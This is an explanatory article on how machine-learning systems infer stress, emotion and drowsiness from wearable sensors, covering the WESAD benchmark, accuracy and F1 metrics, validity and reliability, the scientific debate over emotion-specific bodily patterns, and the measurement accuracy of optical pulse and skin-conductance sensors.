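# Inferring emotional and cognitive states from sensors with machine learning: validity and reliability

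## What the systems claim to measure and how they produce a score

Physiological state recognition uses machine learning to estimate how a person feels or functions from sensors on or near the body. Software turns a stream of readings from a wristband, chest strap or scalp electrodes into a score for stress, emotion, mental workload or drowsiness. The work on emotion belongs to affective computing, the branch of computer science that tries to build machines that recognise and respond to human feelings.

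The usual argument for sensors is that asking people how they feel has weaknesses. In *From Stress to Affect*, Hagos and Aryal (2026) argue that questionnaires and clinical interviews cannot run all day and that people misreport, whereas wearable devices supply "objective, real-time indicators of affective state". The readings are objective in the sense that a wrist sensor measures how well the skin conducts electricity, regardless of what the wearer would prefer. Claiming that the wearer is stressed goes further, because no sensor records stress. Stress is what measurement specialists call the construct, the thing a score should measure.

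### What the sensors record

Electrodermal activity (EDA) is change in how well the skin conducts electricity. Sweat makes skin conduct better, and the sympathetic nervous system, which readies the body for effort, controls the sweat glands. A device tracks this by passing a very small current between electrodes. *Electrodermal Activity (EDA) for Stress Detection* (Liu and Ning, 2026) separates the signal into a slow background level and brief responses on top of it. The background level varies with the person and the surroundings. The responses typically rise over one to three seconds and take another two to ten to fall halfway back. Heat and exercise also make people sweat, so EDA can rise for reasons unrelated to emotion.

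Photoplethysmography (PPG) measures the pulse with light. A diode shines into the skin, and blood absorbs part of the light, so the amount that returns rises and falls with each heartbeat. Counting the peaks in this signal gives heart rate, and timing the gaps between them gives heart rate variability (HRV). One common HRV formula takes the difference between each gap and the next, squares the differences, averages them and takes the square root. Gaps of 800, 850 and 790 milliseconds give about 55 milliseconds. Can, Mahesh and André (2023) explain in *Approaches, Applications, and Challenges in Physiological Emotion Recognition* that heart rate alone is ambiguous because it rises both when the sympathetic system becomes more active and when the calming parasympathetic system becomes less active. They recommend HRV measures to help tell these apart.

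Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to measure the combined electrical activity of very large numbers of nerve cells. It shows precisely when activity occurs but only roughly where. Analysts usually split the signal by frequency. Can and colleagues associate waves of 8 to 13 cycles a second with relaxation, slower theta waves with drowsiness and daydreaming, and waves of 14 to 30 cycles a second with focus and problem-solving. The electrodes also pick up signals from blinks, muscles and the heart.

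Skin temperature changes slowly and can rise or fall. *Why Nonlinear Models Matter*, a 2025 paper on wearable signals, attributes these changes both to stress, which narrows blood vessels, and to exercise, which generates heat. Can and colleagues put the change due to arousal at only 0.1 to 0.2 °C, and a walk outdoors can easily cause a larger one. An accelerometer records movement, which is mainly useful here for showing when a fast pulse came from physical activity, such as climbing stairs. Phone-use data record behaviour, such as when someone unlocks the screen, types, calls, or travels. Some wearables also record behaviour. The badge in *Stress Detection Using Wearable Physiological and Sociometric Sensors* (2026) has a microphone, an accelerometer, and transmitters that detect when two wearers are close together or facing each other.

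### The states that the scores name

In this literature, an emotion is a short-lived response to something in particular. Category schemes give each emotion a name. The psychologist Paul Ekman proposed six basic ones (anger, fear, sadness, enjoyment, disgust and surprise), and later lists include up to 27. James Russell's circumplex model instead places every feeling on two scales, valence (how pleasant it is) and arousal (how activated the person is). Contentment is pleasant and calm. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and highly activated, so the two scales do little to separate them. *FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of models on 19 datasets, splits each scale into high and low to get four classes, which gives fear and anger the same label.

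Stress is harder to define. *Introducing WESAD, a Multimodal Dataset for Wearable Stress and Affect Detection* (Schmidt, Reiss and colleagues, 2018) uses an old physiological definition, the body's "nonspecific response" to any demand on it. By that definition, an exam, a sprint for the bus and a surprise party can all be stressful. Liu and Ning distinguish distress from eustress, which improves performance, and link persistent distress to heart disease and cognitive decline. A stress score may therefore refer to something much broader than the health problem that motivates measuring stress.

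Mood lasts longer than an emotion, for hours or days, and often isn't about anything obvious. Mental workload is how much of a person's mental capacity a task takes up, attention is whether the person's mind is on the task, and drowsiness is how close the person is to falling asleep. These last three states concern how a person is functioning more than how they feel, so someone can be overloaded and still enjoy the task.

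In practice, researchers use different names for what the same sensor data measure. The MAUS dataset contains sweat and pulse readings from 22 people doing the n-back task, a memory exercise in which they judged whether each item matched the one that appeared n steps earlier. Liu and Ning list MAUS among datasets for stress detection, while Singh and colleagues include it among emotion datasets and convert its task conditions into levels of valence and arousal.

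### One recording, from wristband to score

Recent EDA studies rely heavily on WESAD, a dataset that Schmidt and colleagues recorded at a Bosch research centre, so it is a good example of how a signal becomes a score. Seventeen people took part, but sensors failed on two, leaving twelve men and three women with an average age of 27.5. Each wore an Empatica E4 wristband and a chest strap for about two hours.

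The session began with twenty minutes of reading magazines, to record a neutral baseline. To induce amusement, participants watched eleven funny clips over six and a half minutes. To induce stress, they took the Trier Social Stress Test. They had three minutes to prepare a speech about their own strengths and weaknesses, then spoke for five minutes to a panel whose members posed as human resources specialists. The panel then had them count down from 2023 in steps of 17 for five minutes, starting again after every mistake. A seven-minute breathing meditation followed each of the two conditions, and their order varied between participants. Participants' average arousal rating was 2.5 after the magazines and 6.8 after the stress test, while their average valence rating dropped from 6.7 to 4.5. The clips changed the ratings much less, with arousal at 3.0 and valence at 7.5.

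**Signal.** The wristband took 64 pulse readings a second, 32 readings of acceleration, and four each of EDA and skin temperature.

Schmidt and colleagues cleaned the EDA signal by filtering out any part of it faster than five cycles a second. This matters for the chest strap, which takes 700 readings a second; a sensor that takes four readings a second cannot represent changes that fast anyway. They then used peak-finding software to locate the heartbeats in the pulse wave. Choosing a filter involves judgement. For example, *PULSE* (2025), which uses the same dataset, keeps only pulse frequencies between 0.5 and 2 cycles a second, or 30 to 120 beats a minute, so the filter weakens the main rhythm of a faster heart along with the noise.

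The software cut the physiological signals into 60-second windows, starting a new one every quarter of a second. Roughly nine hours of recording from fifteen people produced about 133,000 windows. Because each window shares all but a quarter of a second with its neighbour, this count makes the dataset look much larger than it is. Some windows can also span two conditions. *PULSE* avoids this by keeping only windows that fall entirely within one condition.

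Each window became a row of numbers, called features. The EDA features included the average, range, slope and number of brief responses. The pulse features included average heart rate and several measures of HRV.

Schmidt and colleagues labelled every window from the stress test "stress", those from the magazines "baseline", and those from the clips "amusement". These stimulus labels come from the timetable, even though the researchers had also collected questionnaires about how people felt. The benchmark left out the meditation periods.

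Schmidt and colleagues compared five standard classifiers. A random forest, which combines many decision trees (here, 100), was the most accurate on the wristband's physiological signals. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether average heart rate exceeds some value, and training selects the questions that best separate the labels. The researchers trained the forest on fourteen people, tested it on the fifteenth, and repeated this until everyone had been the test case.

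If 80 of a model's 100 decision trees vote for stress, the software can output the word "stress" or the number 80. The number is the share of trees that voted for stress, so 80 doesn't necessarily mean twice as much stress as 40. Consumer devices show similar-looking scores, but their makers may calculate them differently. Garmin's *Heart Rate Variability and Stress Level* describes a scale from 0 to 100 that its watches derive from heart rate variability (HRV) while the wearer is inactive, with 26 to 50 as low stress and 76 to 100 as high. Garmin lists training, sleep and nutrition among the things that affect it.

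### Counting hits and errors

Schmidt and colleagues published the full counts for their best three-way classifier, which used physiological signals from the chest strap. Each row below is a true condition, and each column is the classifier's output.

| True condition | Output: baseline | Output: stress | Output: amusement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 64,577 | 1,408 | 4,444 |
| Stress | 3,968 | 34,997 | 899 |
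| Amusement | 12,153 | 2,374 | 7,773 |

The table's headings do not make clear which way to read it, but only this reading reproduces the paper's shares of 53% baseline, 30% stress and 17% amusement.

Accuracy is the share of all windows that the classifier got right, here 107,347 out of 132,593, or 81%. A program that labeled every window "baseline" would score 53%, so accuracy means little unless you know how common each state was.

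The F1 score is calculated for one state at a time and combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are correct. The classifier labelled 38,779 windows as stress and was right about 34,997 of them, a precision of 90%. Recall is the share of true cases found. The classifier found 34,997 of the 39,864 stress windows, a recall of 88%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.89 here. The harmonic mean stays near the lower figure, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 just by flagging every window.

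For amusement, precision is 59%, recall is 35% and F1 is 0.44. The classifier labeled more than half of the amusement windows as baseline, which is not apparent from the overall 81%. The average F1 over the three states is 0.73, compared with 0.23 for the program that always outputs baseline. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that amusement causes only subtle changes in the body, and that the clips had little effect on how people felt.

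### Reliability and validity

All these figures measure how well the system's output matches the experiment's schedule of conditions. Schmidt and colleagues noticed that breathing was an especially strong signal for detecting stress, and that participants had talked during the stress test but were silent during the other conditions. The system may therefore have been partly detecting speech rather than stress. Accuracy can't be used to tell which, because detecting either one would produce the same correct classifications.

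The American Educational Research Association's *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use. A device is therefore never valid in general. The same score might be good enough for studying group averages but unfit for judging an employee.

*Reliability in Educational Measurement* (Lee and Harris, 2025) treats reliability as how far scores agree when someone repeats the measurement, and points out that the investigator has to decide what counts as a repeat. That decision takes some care with stress, because stress itself changes. A person's scores on Monday and Tuesday may differ and both be right, but two watches worn by the same person at the same moment should agree.

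The Body Response alert on Google's Fitbit Sense 2 watch shows how reliability and validity can differ. Google trained it using a session much like WESAD's, with a mock job interview and a surprise maths test in front of three judges. Google's *How we trained Fitbit’s Body Response feature to detect stress* acknowledges that a first date or a big party produces many of the same signals. On its page for the later Pixel Watch 4, Google likewise explains that the algorithm picks up positive stress, such as excitement.

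If someone wore one of these watches on each wrist through several happy first dates, and both sent an alert every time, the alerts would be consistent. Interpreting them as signs of distress would still be wrong, and more dates would not reveal the error because it would be the same each time. Lee and Harris make the general point that bias can reduce validity without affecting reliability. The same alerts could be valid as a measure of bodily arousal. Google asks wearers to log how they felt, which provides information the sensors lack. It also had people wear prototypes for a week and found that the algorithm could identify the periods of stress they logged, but it doesn't report the number of misses or false alarms.

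### From a score to a decision

These systems are most familiar from watches, and Google Research's *What does electrodermal sensing reveal?* dates continuous wrist EDA in consumer models to September 2022. Can and colleagues propose using them in clinics, to screen early for mental disorders and send reports to physicians, and in dangerous jobs, to track workers and notify the authorities when fatigue or stress builds up. The European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026) announced that all new cars and vans in the EU must warn distracted drivers from 7 July 2026. The EU's separate drowsiness warning, as the Commission defines it, infers fatigue from driving and steering patterns and needs no sensor on the body. There is also interest in education, and one dataset in Singh and colleagues' collection covers 44 people at a university over 13 weeks.

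A mistaken prompt to take a few deep breaths costs almost nothing. Suppose instead that a haulage firm takes a driver off shift because a wristband's drowsiness score has crossed a threshold. That decision depends on a series of claims, any of which can fail while the others hold:

1. Drowsiness changes the body in a way that other states do not. For emotions, psychologists have long disputed whether anything of the kind is true.
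2. The sensor records the change on a moving person, and would record it again.
3. The training labels identified people who were drowsy, and not merely people doing a task that usually makes people drowsy.
4. The published accuracy comes from data that played no part in building the model.
5. The accuracy holds for this driver, this device and this cab, and a given score means the same thing whatever group the driver belongs to.
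6. Outside the laboratory, the score still agrees with independent evidence, such as what drivers report or how well they drive.
7. Enough of the drivers whom the system flags are in fact drowsy to justify what happens to them, and the law allows the firm to act on the score.

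## How closely bodily signals track particular emotions

A wristband can distinguish fear from excitement only if the two affect the body differently. Psychologists have argued since the 1880s about whether they do. The question is hard partly because the nerves that speed up the pulse and make the palms sweat also serve other functions, such as maintaining blood pressure and cooling the skin.

### Two sets of nerves

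The sympathetic and parasympathetic nerves are two branches of the autonomic nervous system, which regulates organs mostly outside voluntary control. Sympathetic nerves release chemicals that make the heart beat faster and harder, while the vagus nerve, the main parasympathetic route, releases one that slows it. At rest, the vagus keeps the heart well below the rate it would have on its own, so the pulse can rise simply because the vagus becomes less active.

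The vagus nerve can change the heart's timing within about a beat, whereas the sympathetic nerves take several seconds, so rapid beat-to-beat variation comes mostly from the vagus. Much of this variation follows breathing, with the heart speeding up slightly on the in-breath and slowing on the out-breath. Can and colleagues describe this rhythm as an index of parasympathetic activity. When vagal activity drops, the gaps between beats become more even and heart rate variability (HRV) falls. But HRV also depends on how someone breathes, so starting to talk can change it even if the person's mood stays the same.

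The sweat glands are controlled mainly by the sympathetic nervous system, so electrodermal activity (EDA) is less ambiguous about which nerves are active, but it is no better at showing why they are active. Can and colleagues explain that moisture helps the hands grip during a fight or an escape.

Running for a bus, standing up, excitement and fear can all raise the pulse and lower heart rate variability (HRV). During a run the muscles need more oxygen, so vagus nerve activity falls, and the sympathetic nerves take over as the effort grows. Standing up sends blood towards the legs, and a reflex protects blood pressure by adjusting the same two sets of nerves. The excitement of a televised penalty shoot-out and the fear caused by a strange noise at night both prepare the body to act. Running, excitement and fear can also cause sweating.

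The same feeling can also produce different readings. Can and colleagues cite studies in which people hid the facial signs of an emotion. Their faces moved less and signs of sympathetic activity, such as blood pressure, rose, but they reported feeling the same as before. People who instead reinterpreted the situation had a lower heart rate. Two employees who find the same meeting equally infuriating could therefore get quite different scores, depending on how each copes.

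### The case for distinct patterns

William James argued in 1884 that bodily changes come before the feeling, and that "our feeling of the same changes as they occur IS the emotion". When someone runs from a bear, their fear is the feeling of their body reacting. If James is right, fear and anger must involve different bodily changes, because otherwise nobody could tell them apart by how they feel. *Feelings and the body* (Friedman, 2010) points out that James restricted the theory to strong, standard emotions with a distinct bodily expression.

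The physiologist Walter Cannon thought bodily responses were too crude to distinguish one emotion from another. He cut the sympathetic nerves that carried signals from the organs of cats, and the cats still hissed when provoked. He also argued that fighting and fleeing require the same general increase in sympathetic activity, so anger and fear should produce similar bodily signals.

Later physiological research undermined the idea of a single surge. Kreibig (2010), in *Autonomic nervous system activity in emotion*, cites evidence that separate sympathetic and parasympathetic pathways serve each organ, with very little cross-talk. The brain can speed up the heart without making the palms sweat, so distinct patterns are at least anatomically possible. Kreibig also describes the psychologist Gerhard Stemmler's argument for expecting such patterns, which is that emotions have different goals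 and each should prepare the body for its own. This preparation occurs even in experimentally paralysed animals, so it cannot be just a by-product of movement.

In 1983 Paul Ekman, Robert Levenson and Wallace Friesen published an experiment with 16 participants that linked facial expressions of particular emotions to changes in autonomic activity. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) lists the experiment's heart-rate changes on a standardised scale called Fisher's z: 0.25 for anger, 0.13 for fear, 0.09 for both happiness and sadness, and −0.05 for disgust. With 16 people, the standard error of each figure is about 0.28, nearly as large as the gap between anger and disgust. Comparing each person's responses across emotions can detect smaller differences than that error suggests, but 16 people are still too few to establish how anger affects heart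 rate in general.

Kreibig's review covered 134 publications and found "considerable" specificity in bodily responses, provided that researchers distinguish subtypes of each emotion, such as disgust at contamination and disgust at mutilation. Siegel and colleagues object that Kreibig reported the "modal" response for each emotion without defining the term numerically, did not adjust for the size of the studies and did not estimate how much they varied.

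The subtypes can also make it impossible to disprove the claim that emotions have distinct bodily patterns. If two studies of disgust disagree, a reviewer can always decide that they induced different kinds of disgust. The split may well be correct, since a filthy toilet and an open wound are different things to react to, but researchers should test it on data other than the data that suggested it.

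### The case for variable patterns

Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, expects no fixed bodily pattern for any emotion. In her theory of constructed emotion, anger is a category that people use to group quite different episodes. Someone may shout, cry, freeze or smile in anger, and each of these places different demands on the heart and lungs. In *Variation is the norm*, Barrett stresses that bodily responses are still not random, because the body is responding to the situation.

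Both sides can cite James. Siegel and colleagues quote his remark that "Fear of getting wet is not the same as fear of a bear", while Kreibig quotes him as saying that different men's fears still resemble one another enough to deserve the same name. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* describes a middle position, the prototype view, in which episodes of fear differ but fear still has a typical pattern by which to recognise it.

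Siegel and colleagues conducted the largest test. Barrett is one of its senior authors, so supporters of one side designed it. The team searched English-language papers from 1950 to 2013 and found about 200 laboratory studies that induced an emotion in healthy adults and compared the body's response with a baseline. The studies had 8,443 participants and supplied 739 separate effects.

Siegel and colleagues left out most studies of "stress", keeping only those with tasks that other researchers routinely used to provoke one particular emotion. For example, they counted harassing people during an evaluation as a way to provoke anger. Their findings therefore apply mainly to telling emotions apart, and much less to telling stress from rest.

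The table gives some of their averages. Each is a Cohen's d, the change from baseline divided by the spread of the measurements. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. An asterisk means the 95% confidence interval includes zero.

| Induced state | Heart rate | HRV | Brief skin responses | Breathing rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Anger | 0.52 | −0.18* | 0.45 | 1.47 |
| Fear | 0.49 | 0.45* | 0.61 | 0.91 |
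| Sadness | 0.36 | −0.02* | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Happiness | 0.33 | 0.19* | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Disgust | 0.07* | 0.09* | 0.48 | 0.08* |
| Neutral | 0.21* | −0.09* | 0.15* | −0.09* |

Brief skin responses increased by a similar amount in all five emotions. HRV did not change reliably in any of them, so it did not distinguish the emotions here, although it may help to separate the two branches of the nervous system. Breathing looks more promising, but the figure for anger comes from only 109 people and the results behind it vary widely. The published table may also contain copying errors for sadness, because the average and interval for skin responses are identical to those for anger, and those for heart rate are identical to those for diastolic blood pressure in sadness.

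Siegel and colleagues conclude that none of the average changes was specific to one emotion. This is true in that no single change would identify an emotion, but some averages did differ between emotions. Heart rate rose clearly more in anger than in disgust, with non-overlapping intervals of 0.39 to 0.66 and −0.15 to 0.28. It is unclear whether the emotions themselves explain this difference, because the two averages come largely from different studies. Harassing someone during a task may raise heart rate more than showing them a disgusting film, whatever they feel.

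Results for the same emotion also varied a lot. For heart rate in fear, Siegel and colleagues estimate that 83% of the variability in results came from something other than sampling error. Features such as how the emotion was induced, the presence of other people and the use of a video camera explained no significant variance, although defenders of distinct patterns usually attribute inconsistent results to differences in method. The kind of participant sometimes mattered more. In studies of fear, heart rate rose markedly in samples from the general community but hardly changed in samples of students.

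Levenson also replies that laboratory methods are too mild, and that distinct patterns appear when an emotion is strong enough. Siegel and colleagues rated how rigorously each study induced its emotion, and the ratings made no significant difference to the results. But even a carefully chosen film clip evokes much weaker fear than a real burglar, so laboratory studies cannot rule out Levenson's explanation.

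Disagreement between studies also does not directly confirm Barrett's theory, which is about differences between episodes of an emotion, including episodes in one person's life. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that few experiments vary the situation systematically or measure what it demands of the body. Their data are evidence against a strong, consistent pattern for each emotion, but it is still unknown whether the remaining variation depends on the situation, as Barrett expects.

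### What a successful classifier shows

Emotions that look alike on each signal separately might still differ in how the signals combine. Heart rate goes up in both anger and fear, but blood pressure or breathing might change differently. This possibility is the best reply to the sceptics, and machine learning is well suited to testing it.

Two experiments appear to support the idea that different emotions produce different patterns of bodily signals. Stephens, Christie and Friedman in 2010 and Kragel and LaBar in 2013 used music and film clips to induce emotions, and each team found combinations of autonomic signals that distinguished them. Siegel and colleagues accept these results but note that the combinations differed between the two experiments, even though the clips and procedure were the same. This makes it harder to attribute the variation to differences in method. But if many combinations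 distinguish the emotions about equally well, as often happens when signals are correlated, two small samples could easily yield different ones.

Siegel and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict, from the results of past studies, which of the six conditions in the table each had induced. The classifiers got 76 of 241 cases right (31.5%), one more than they would have got by always answering "anger".

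This is a weak test of the reply. Each case was an average from a whole study, and averaging blurs any pattern in the individual recordings. More than half of the values were also missing, because most studies had measured only a few signals. The researchers filled the gaps with a matrix-completion algorithm, the kind of method Netflix uses to guess how a viewer would rate a film. A classifier working on complete recordings from individuals could do much better, as the two earlier experiments suggest.

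Even accurate classification may not show that each emotion has a consistent bodily pattern, because a classifier only has to pick the average closest to each case. Suppose that anger raises the pulse by an average of 10 beats a minute and breathing by 4 breaths, while sadness raises the pulse by 2 and leaves breathing unchanged. One participant's pulse rises by 7 and their breathing by 1. If a beat and a breath count equally, this person is about 4.2 units from the anger average and 5.1 from the sadness average, so the classifier labels the case "anger". The label may be correct, but the person does not show the anger pattern. Siegel and colleagues compare such patterns to the average middle-class American family, which had 3.13 members in 2014, a size no actual family has.

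An above-chance result shows that the signals contain some information about which condition a person was in, but that information may not come from the emotion. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* notes that researchers typically pick clips or scenarios that separate the emotions as well as possible, and treat successful classification as evidence of a biological marker. If the frightening clips are loud and the sad ones slow, a classifier can succeed by detecting responses to loudness and pace.

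In *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions*, healthy older adults watched short videos meant to evoke five emotions. Certain combinations of autonomic activity were more common in some emotion trials than in others. But everyone saw the videos in the same order, and the researchers could not rule out that order or tiredness influenced the results.

Siegel and colleagues also used an algorithm to sort the study results into four to six groups without using the labels for which emotion each study had induced. The overlap between these groups and the emotion labels was about 0.07, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). This test has the same blurring and missing data as their classifier, so it does not show that individual recordings lack natural groups. It does show why success with labelled examples is weaker evidence than it looks, because the labels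 determine which differences the algorithm searches for.

A classifier that chooses among six equally common emotions and gets 40% right does far better than the 17% expected from guessing, but it is still wrong more often than right. It will also assign one of those six emotions to a recording of someone carrying shopping upstairs, unless its developers have given it a way to decline.

The dispute over fingerprints may matter less to an engineer than it seems to. Spam filters work even though no word appears in every spam message. A stress detector could likewise work if its statistical pattern held up for new people in new situations, even if no feature were common to every episode of stress. But the patterns didn't match between two nearly identical experiments, which is a bad sign for such a detector. Siegel and colleagues suggest the more modest goal of using machine learning to find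 patterns within one individual, which avoids the problem of differences between people.

### From a raised pulse back to a feeling

In experiments, researchers induce a state such as fear and measure how people's hearts respond. A watch has to infer the state from the heart's activity. Psychologists and neuroscientists call this reverse inference, and it can fail even when the original experiment was sound.

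The likelihood ratio measures how much a signal should change one's mind:

likelihood ratio = P(signal given state) / P(signal given no state)

A signal's likelihood ratio is how often it occurs when people are in a given state, divided by how often it occurs when they are not. Multiplying the odds of the state before seeing the signal by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. A ratio of 1 means the signal is useless, because it is equally common whether or not people are in that state.

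In an invented example, a person's pulse is raised in 70% of their stressed moments and 50% of their unstressed ones, so a raised pulse is 1.4 times as likely when they are stressed. If stress and its absence were equally likely beforehand, observing a raised pulse would increase the odds of stress from 1 to 1.4, and its probability from 50% to about 58%. The final probability would be lower if stress were rarer to begin with. A raised pulse is weak evidence of stress here because it is also common in unstressed moments, which is not apparent from the 70% figure alone.

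These numbers are close to what the averages from Siegel and colleagues imply. If readings follow bell curves of equal width, their effect size of 0.52 for heart rate in anger means that about 70% of angry readings fall above the baseline average, compared with 50% of baseline readings. For fear, the effect size is 0.49 and the share is about 69%. A heart rate above the baseline average is therefore weak evidence of anger as opposed to rest, because it is about 1.4 times as likely in anger. It is almost no evidence of anger as opposed to fear, because it is only about 1.02 times as likely in anger. A device calibrated to its wearer's usual heart rate could do better, because much of the spread in these studies comes from differences between people.

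The ratio also depends on what "no state" includes. In a laboratory, it may mean sitting quietly with a magazine. If a raised pulse occurs in 70% of stressful minutes and 10% of minutes with the magazine, the ratio is 7. In everyday life, unstressed moments include climbing stairs, drinking coffee, hearing good news and arguing about football, so the 10% may become 50% and the ratio would fall to 1.4. A raised pulse would then be weak evidence of stress instead of fairly strong evidence, even though the device and the wearer's response to stress haven't changed. This is one reason stress scores can rise with excitement.

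Classifiers can beat chance by combining weak signals. Five signals that each have a ratio of 1.4 would have a combined ratio of 1.4⁵, or about 5.4, if they were independent once the state is known. That would raise the probability of that state from 50% to 84%. But pulse, sweating and breathing are not independent, since climbing a flight of stairs raises all of them. If two signals always rise and fall together, the second adds nothing and the ratio stays at 1.4.

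Information about the situation may help more than another signal controlled by the same nerves. Suppose the watch ignores any moment when its accelerometer detects movement, and a raised pulse still occurs in 70% of the remaining stressed moments but in only 20% of the unstressed ones. A raised pulse is then 3.5 times as likely in a stressed moment as in an unstressed one. Excitement remains a problem because it can raise the pulse of someone who is sitting still.

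### Why arousal seems easier than valence

Researchers usually expect arousal to be easier to detect than valence. The sympathetic nervous system prepares the body for action, and people may need to act on both good and bad news. Sweating should therefore indicate how activated someone is but reveal little about whether they are enjoying it. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* summarises research that links skin conductance and pupil size more closely to arousal, and heart rate, facial muscle activity and the startle reflex to valence.

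Siegel and colleagues left valence and arousal for a separate report, but their averages allow a rough check. Sweating fits arousal well, since brief skin responses increased by 0.50 in happiness and by 0.45 to 0.61 in the four unpleasant emotions, against 0.15 for neutral material. Heart rate fits valence less well. Its increase in happiness, at 0.33, falls between disgust at 0.07 and anger at 0.52, so a higher heart rate could mean a pleasant or an unpleasant emotion. An earlier meta-analysis of 22 studies by John Cacioppo and colleagues did find that negative emotions produced stronger autonomic responses than positive ones, and that this difference was more consistent than those between particular emotions. As Kreibig notes, however, it included only one positive emotion, happiness, and five negative ones.

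The WESAD classifier was much better at detecting stress than amusement. This is weak evidence that bodily signals track arousal more closely than particular emotions, because the funny clips had barely changed how people felt. A fair comparison would need pleasant and unpleasant experiences that people found equally arousing.

EEG may be different because it records brain activity and does not depend on the sympathetic nerves. Can and colleagues cite studies in which the left prefrontal cortex was relatively more active during positive emotions and the right during negative ones. Alpha waves tend to weaken where the cortex is more active, so researchers compare their strength on the two sides. Gkintoni and Halkiopoulos (2025), in *Mapping EEG Metrics to Human Affective and Cognitive Models*, report that this asymmetry indicates valence with 75–85% accuracy. They link arousal to widespread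 changes in faster waves.

Taken at face value, that accuracy is much better than guessing between pleasant and unpleasant, so the usual rule about arousal should not be extended from sweat to EEG without evidence. But Gkintoni and Halkiopoulos combined hundreds of varied studies in a narrative review without formally grading their quality. Their summary gives no matching accuracy for arousal, so it cannot show whether pleasantness or arousal is easier to detect from EEG. They also report that people's alpha rhythms peak anywhere from 7 to 14 cycles a second. The asymmetry measure typically uses a fixed band of 8 to 13, so it misses the strongest part of the rhythm in some people.

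## What the sensors record and how repeatable the readings are

Even if stress changed everyone's body in the same way, a watch could detect it only if its sensor picked up the change. Researchers check this by having people wear the watch and a trusted reference device at the same time. For the heart, the reference is electrocardiography (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the chest and shows each beat as a sharp spike.

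### Pulse sensors

A PPG sensor detects blood arriving under the skin, so it times the pulse rather than the heartbeat. Xu, Liu and colleagues explain in *Accuracy of Photoplethysmography-Derived Pulse Rate Variability Compared with Electrocardiography-Derived Heart Rate Variability* (2026) that the pulse's travel time from the heart changes with blood pressure and the tension of the blood vessels. The pulse wave also has a rounded peak, which is harder for software to locate than the spike on an ECG.

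Movement makes optical heart rate readings much less accurate, because the sensor slides over the skin, the tissue changes shape and blood shifts underneath. A loose strap lets the sensor slide more, but a very tight one restricts the blood flow that the sensor depends on. Cold also restricts this flow by narrowing the vessels in the skin. During walking, the software can report the rhythm of the steps as the pulse. Bent, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating sources of inaccuracy in wearable optical heart rate sensors*, tested six wearables on 53 people and found that the average error in heart rate was 30% higher during activity than at rest. Typing often caused nearly as much error as walking.

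Those devices are now old, but a newer test found the same problem. Sinichi, Gevonden and Krabbendam (2025), in *Quality in Question*, compared four PPG devices with an ECG in 40 people. Thirty-four of them wore one of these devices, the EmbracePlus, which is the successor to the Empatica E4 wristband used in WESAD. The table shows the correlation between its readings and the ECG's across people, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. The HRV measure is the one based on how much successive gaps between heartbeats differ, on a logarithmic scale.

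| Condition | Heart rate | HRV | Beats found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sitting | 0.99 | 0.79 | 99% |
| Slow breathing | 0.99 | 0.87 | 100% |
| Standing | 0.94 | 0.49 | 98% |
| Mental arithmetic | 0.75 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Walking | 0.38 | 0.34 | 89% |
| Cycling | −0.02 | 0.11 | 67% |

During cycling, the wristband's heart rates were on average 38 beats a minute too low and unrelated to the true rates. That may not matter much to someone who only wants to measure stress at a desk. The arithmetic result is more worrying because researchers use this kind of task to cause stress. Participants hardly moved, as they sat with their hands on their thighs and counted down aloud from 1022 in steps of 13. The HRV correlation of 0.31 is imprecise because the sample was small (95% interval −0.03 to 0.59), but even the top of that range is well below the correlation for sitting.

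Timing errors affect HRV more than heart rate because HRV depends on small differences in the gaps between beats. If a heart beats exactly every 800 milliseconds, its HRV is zero. If the software places one beat 40 milliseconds late, the gaps become 800, 840, 760 and 800 milliseconds. The average is still 800, which gives the correct heart rate of 75 beats per minute, but the HRV formula now gives about 57 milliseconds. Sinichi and colleagues' cleaning software usually removed a gap only if it differed by more than 25% from the average of its neighbours, so it would not remove this error.

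Errors of this kind usually make HRV look too high, whereas stress is supposed to lower it. Sinichi and colleagues report average differences on a logarithmic scale. Converted back, these mean that the EmbracePlus overestimated HRV by a factor of about 1.4 during sitting and 2.5 during arithmetic. Going from sitting to arithmetic would therefore multiply the reading by about 1.8 even if the wearer's HRV stayed the same. If HRV fell by 40%, the wristband would show a rise of about 8%.

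Other sensors did better. The HeartMath Inner Balance, an ear clip sold for biofeedback, had an HRV correlation of 0.95 during sitting, though this also fell during arithmetic, to 0.63. It followed heart rate almost perfectly, even during walking. The makers market the EmbracePlus as "research-grade" and the ear clip as a consumer product, but Sinichi and colleagues point out that no regulation defines "research-grade". For the EmbracePlus, they tested only the heartbeats that Empatica's software had detected, so better software might get more accurate readings from the same raw signal.

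Most of the reassuring evidence about PPG comes from people at rest. Xu and colleagues found 43 eligible studies of healthy people but could pool only ten. The average HRV from PPG differed from the ECG average by about 0.19 standard deviations on the measure used above, which is small. But individual readings can be badly wrong in both directions even when the group average is nearly right. *An observational study of the reliability and concurrent validity* (2026) tested athletes and found a correlation of 0.95 between PPG and ECG, with an average difference of only 3 milliseconds. Yet 95% of individual PPG readings were expected to fall between 30 milliseconds too low and 24 milliseconds too high, compared with about 3 too low and 4 too high for a chest strap.

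### Skin conductance sensors

Wrist EDA has disadvantages even when the wearer is still. The wrist has fewer sweat glands than the palm, as *Assessing Day-to-Day Emotion Dynamics Within the Whole Family* (2025) notes, and more of its sweating may serve to cool the body. Laboratories hold the temperature steady (one of the studies below kept its room at 23 °C), but in daily life it changes, for example when a person walks from a cold street into a heated shop. Dry electrodes also need time to make good contact with the skin. If a loose strap lifts an electrode off the skin, the signal can drop suddenly to zero, and a slight shift in the electrode's position can look like a real response.

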